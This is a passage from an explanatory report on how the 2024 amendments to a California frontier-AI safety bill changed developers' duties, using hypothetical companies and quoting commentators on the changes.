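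### Whether the duties became lighter

Under the May 16 text, a company that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations could have claimed an exemption if the model was weaker on every relevant benchmark than another that was already exempt. It could then have skipped the safety protocol, the shutdown capability and the yearly certifications. The June 20 amendments removed this exemption, so the company would have had the full set of duties, and the later drafts added a yearly audit.

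A second company uses better training methods and needs only 5×10^25 operations to match the performance that 10^26 operations achieved in 2024. The May text would have covered its model under the performance test. After the June 5 amendments, the company would have had no duties for that model.

A third company trains the most capable model in the world, well above both thresholds, and could not have claimed the exemption. Its list of duties grew, and by the end of August it would have had to hire an auditor every year, publish its protocol and audit reports, and assess the model before using it in-house. The amendments removed the requirement to implement all the official guidance and the ban on starting a risky training run. The remaining duties also required less certainty about safety and carried fines in fewer cases.

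On balance the amendments weakened the bill, mostly by reducing its reach and the state's power to punish violations early. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen outside the enrolled bill. But a developer that remained covered would have had more to do, and more of it in public, than under the spring versions.

People who assessed the amendments at the time usually looked at only one round. Writing about the June 5 changes, Mowshowitz called the cost test "the Big Flip" and said it "severely weakens" the bill. Mowshowitz welcomed most of the other changes, especially the new limit on responsibility for fine-tuned models, and thought the shutdown changes only clarified what the bill already meant.

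Mowshowitz expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed that December, training with that many operations cost less than $100 million using 8-bit numbers, but not using 16-bit numbers.

Mowshowitz also argued that the cost test saved developers little more than paperwork, because those with weaker models could already claim the exemption. That argument held for only two weeks, until the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption. The cost test then became one of the few protections left for developers of large but harmless models.

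The committee said its June amendments would "clarify and strengthen" the bill and produce a strong framework for oversight, although it added that "the devil will be in the details". The claim was fair for that round, which made outside audits mandatory and replaced "refrain" with a clear prohibition. But later amendments that summer removed two important parts of the framework, the auditor's certificate and the Frontier Model Division.

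Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, acknowledged that the August limit on fines "clarifies and narrows the scope of liability" but said the bill still protected public safety. Critics also thought its basic design had survived. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker on August 19 that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" remained.
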